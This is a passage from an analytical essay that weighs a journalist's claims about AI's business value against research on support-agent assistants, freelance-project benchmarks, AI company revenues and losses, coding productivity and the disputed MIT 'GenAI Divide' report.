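Stewart judged that the bank executive's lookup tool for call center workers might help new employees but wasn't "game-changing". She gave no figures to support this, though a study of a very similar tool already existed.

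Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large American company that sells business software. They finished a first draft in April 2023, a year before Stewart's article. The AI tool in the study monitored customer chats in real time, suggested replies to the agent, and linked to the company's internal documents. It ran on GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, and most of the agents who got the tool received it in late 2020 and early 2021.

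Only two people trained agents to use the tool, so members of the same team got it in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's work after getting the tool with the change in other agents' work over the same period. They needed this comparison because managers chose who went first, and the chosen agents were already better than those who never got the tool. The tool seemed to raise the number of problems solved per hour by 24% before the researchers adjusted for differences between agents, but the gain was 15% after they did.

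With the tool, the least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth didn't solve significantly more and gave slightly worse service. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. Agents also seem to have learned from the tool, since they still finished chats faster during outages than they had before getting it, although outages were rare and those estimates are noisy.

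Stewart was therefore right about who benefits, but new employees are a bigger group than her remark suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact center agents leave each year, and that each departure costs a US company $10,000 to $20,000. With turnover that high, a tool that mainly helps beginners helps much of the staff.

Whether the gain is "game-changing" depends on what it is compared with. If agents solve 15% more problems per hour, a call center can do the same work in about 13% fewer hours, which would matter a great deal to its manager. But if customer service made up 5% of a bank's costs, the bank would save about 0.65% of its total costs, before the price of the tool. The bank's tool may also have done less than the one in the study, where the 15% includes the effect of suggested replies.

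A later experiment gives more reason for caution about quality. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some of the Chinese retailer Alibaba's service agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents who had it worked faster and got better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as other agents' customers to come back with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents improved most. Despite the higher average ratings, ratings fell among the top fifth of agents and more of their customers came back, perhaps because the assistant disrupted how those agents juggled several chats at once.

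### What AI can do without a worker

The assistants in both studies advised a person who remained in charge. Having AI agents carry out a task from start to finish is a harder test of whether the technology works. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compared the AI's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

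In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable results on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for scoring, an increase from 2.5% to 41.3% means going from about 6 acceptable results to about 95.

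The 41% figure doesn't apply to all remote work, because the index leaves out projects that require dealing with a client and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Those are large parts of many jobs. Still, the result goes far beyond anything in Stewart's article, where the most concrete example of AI in use was the bank's lookup tool.

The score also doesn't measure how much a client would save. Suppose a freelancer would charge $200 for a job, and running the AI and checking its work costs $40. The client saves $160 if the AI's work is good enough, but otherwise pays for both, $240 in total.

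| Share of projects the AI completes | Average result per project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $35 loss |
| 20% | Break-even |
| 21% | $2 gain |
| 41.3% | About $43 gain |

With these invented costs, the client would gain nothing as the AI improved eightfold, from 2.5% to 20%, but every improvement beyond that would save money. A company that tried AI on such projects in 2025 and gave up could have made the right decision then, but the same decision could have been wrong a year later. The break-even point also depends heavily on the cost of checking. If checking were so hard that each attempt cost $100, even the 41.3% model would lose money.

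### What the sellers earn

Zino's remark about small revenue no longer applies to the leading AI developers. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. These figures come from the prospectus for its stock market listing, so they are more reliable than most numbers about AI companies.

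Profit is less certain. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Without $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, it would have made about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. But it had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. It can afford this only if sales keep growing quickly, and Nolan reports that quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

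OpenAI is further from making a profit. Forlini reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. The company expected to burn $45 billion in cash during the year. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion.

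OpenAI's $50 billion is annualized revenue, which usually means sales from a shorter period extended to twelve months, not what the company earned in a year. Landymore writes that OpenAI combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products, though the company declined to explain its method to Forlini. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter figure by four gives $68 billion a year, but that may not be comparable to OpenAI's number.

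Copilot has grown too, after a slow start (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). In its last report before October's, Microsoft said it had 30 million paid users, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. At an illustrative price of $20 a month each, they would bring in $7.2 billion a year, only about 2% of Microsoft's annual revenue at its latest quarterly pace.

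Outsiders have to guess at the price because Microsoft still publishes only some of the figures. It gave no new user count on its October 2026 earnings call. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft instead said daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and that customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats had increased more than eightfold. These rates suggest strong growth, but no one can calculate revenue from them without the starting numbers. Stewart's complaint about missing detail still applies, but 30 million paying users are too many for Zino's explanation that the numbers were too small to mention.

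Some of the money also moves between AI companies. Herrera reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing through May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Microsoft's AI revenue can therefore rise before Anthropic's customers have gained anything.

### What the buyers gain

If companies keep paying for AI, that is some evidence that they find it useful, but it isn't conclusive. The fear of looking outdated that Acemoglu described to Stewart could make them buy AI as well as talk about it. Competition between sellers can also help buyers at the sellers' expense. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and its customers kept that money.

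Programmers adopted generative AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with developers from the same week would have been misleading, because many who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

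With all the tools combined, including agents that work on their own, coding activity rose by 180% and the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%. Releases, or finished versions of software, rose by 30%. Agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that comes after writing code, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows what 0.25 implies:

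Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited code, the rise would be no more than 26%, because people would still have to review the code. A company could do better by speeding up reviews or using AI that needs less reviewing.

A 30% rise in releases would still be well worth it if the tools cost much less than 30% of developers' pay. But a release has business value only if somebody uses it. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit. It also wasn't a randomized experiment, and other studies that Demirer and colleagues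 cite disagree with one another. In one randomized trial, coding agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, while other studies found gains of 35% to 40%.

*The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab that reached the news in August 2025, gave a much gloomier figure for buyers. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes it as saying that 5% of integrated AI pilots were extracting millions in value, while most had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact". According to Emerging Europe, the project's explanation was that companies hadn't worked AI into their routines, and that employees were using ChatGPT on their own while official pilots stalled.

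The finding changed as people repeated it. Virtualization Review wrote that 95% of organizations were seeing no return, while the headline of Estrada's *MIT report* (2025) said that 95% of pilots were failing. These claims differ because a company with one successful pilot and nine unsuccessful ones has still had a return. Investors took the report as a verdict on AI as a whole, but Fortune (2025) said the research hadn't quite found that.

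The 95% failure rate may not follow from the report's data. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) argues that the closest the report comes to counting failures is a chart of how many specialized tools get from pilot to regular use. Futuriom mocks the result as "5% of 20%". If 20% of organizations ran a pilot and 5% put a tool into regular use, then the failure rate among those that ran a pilot was 75%. Futuriom quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton School professor, who called on the project to release its full data or retract the report.

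A pilot can succeed without measurably affecting profit, so even a correct count of pilots with no measurable effect wouldn't be a count of failures. The company in *Generative AI at Work* began with a pilot of about 50 agents, roughly half of whom got the tool. A 15% gain for 25 agents equals the work of three or four people, which no Fortune 500 company would notice in its profits. The pilot would therefore have been counted in the 95%, although the tool worked and the company later gave it to many more agents.

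### Somewhere in the middle

Stewart ends her article by predicting that the most optimistic and pessimistic views are likely wrong and the truth will be "somewhere in the middle". But the extremes she began with are very far apart. The sales figures make the comparison with the metaverse hard to defend, while a few years of business results can't settle whether AI will kill everyone.

Almost everything else counts as the middle. Stewart's prediction would have been right if AI in 2026 could only help call center workers find documents, and it is equally right if AI completes two-fifths of a set of freelance projects. A manager deciding how much to spend on AI would need to know which of these to expect.

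The prediction also treats optimism as a single scale. In the spring of 2024, one forecaster might have said that AI would do a large share of such freelance projects by the end of 2026, and another that OpenAI would be losing billions of dollars a quarter. The first would have sounded like an extreme optimist and the second like a pessimist, yet both would have been right. Someone who chose a position halfway between them would have expected weaker technology and healthier finances than there turned out to be.

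Stewart took more of a risk when she wrote that there were plenty of reasons to believe AI wasn't "the dot-com bubble 2.0". Better technology alone can't prove her right, because the internet also worked and many people who invested in it in the late 1990s still lost their money. Her claim depends on profits eventually justifying the spending. Herrera reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly in data centers, and it will take years to find out whether that pays off.
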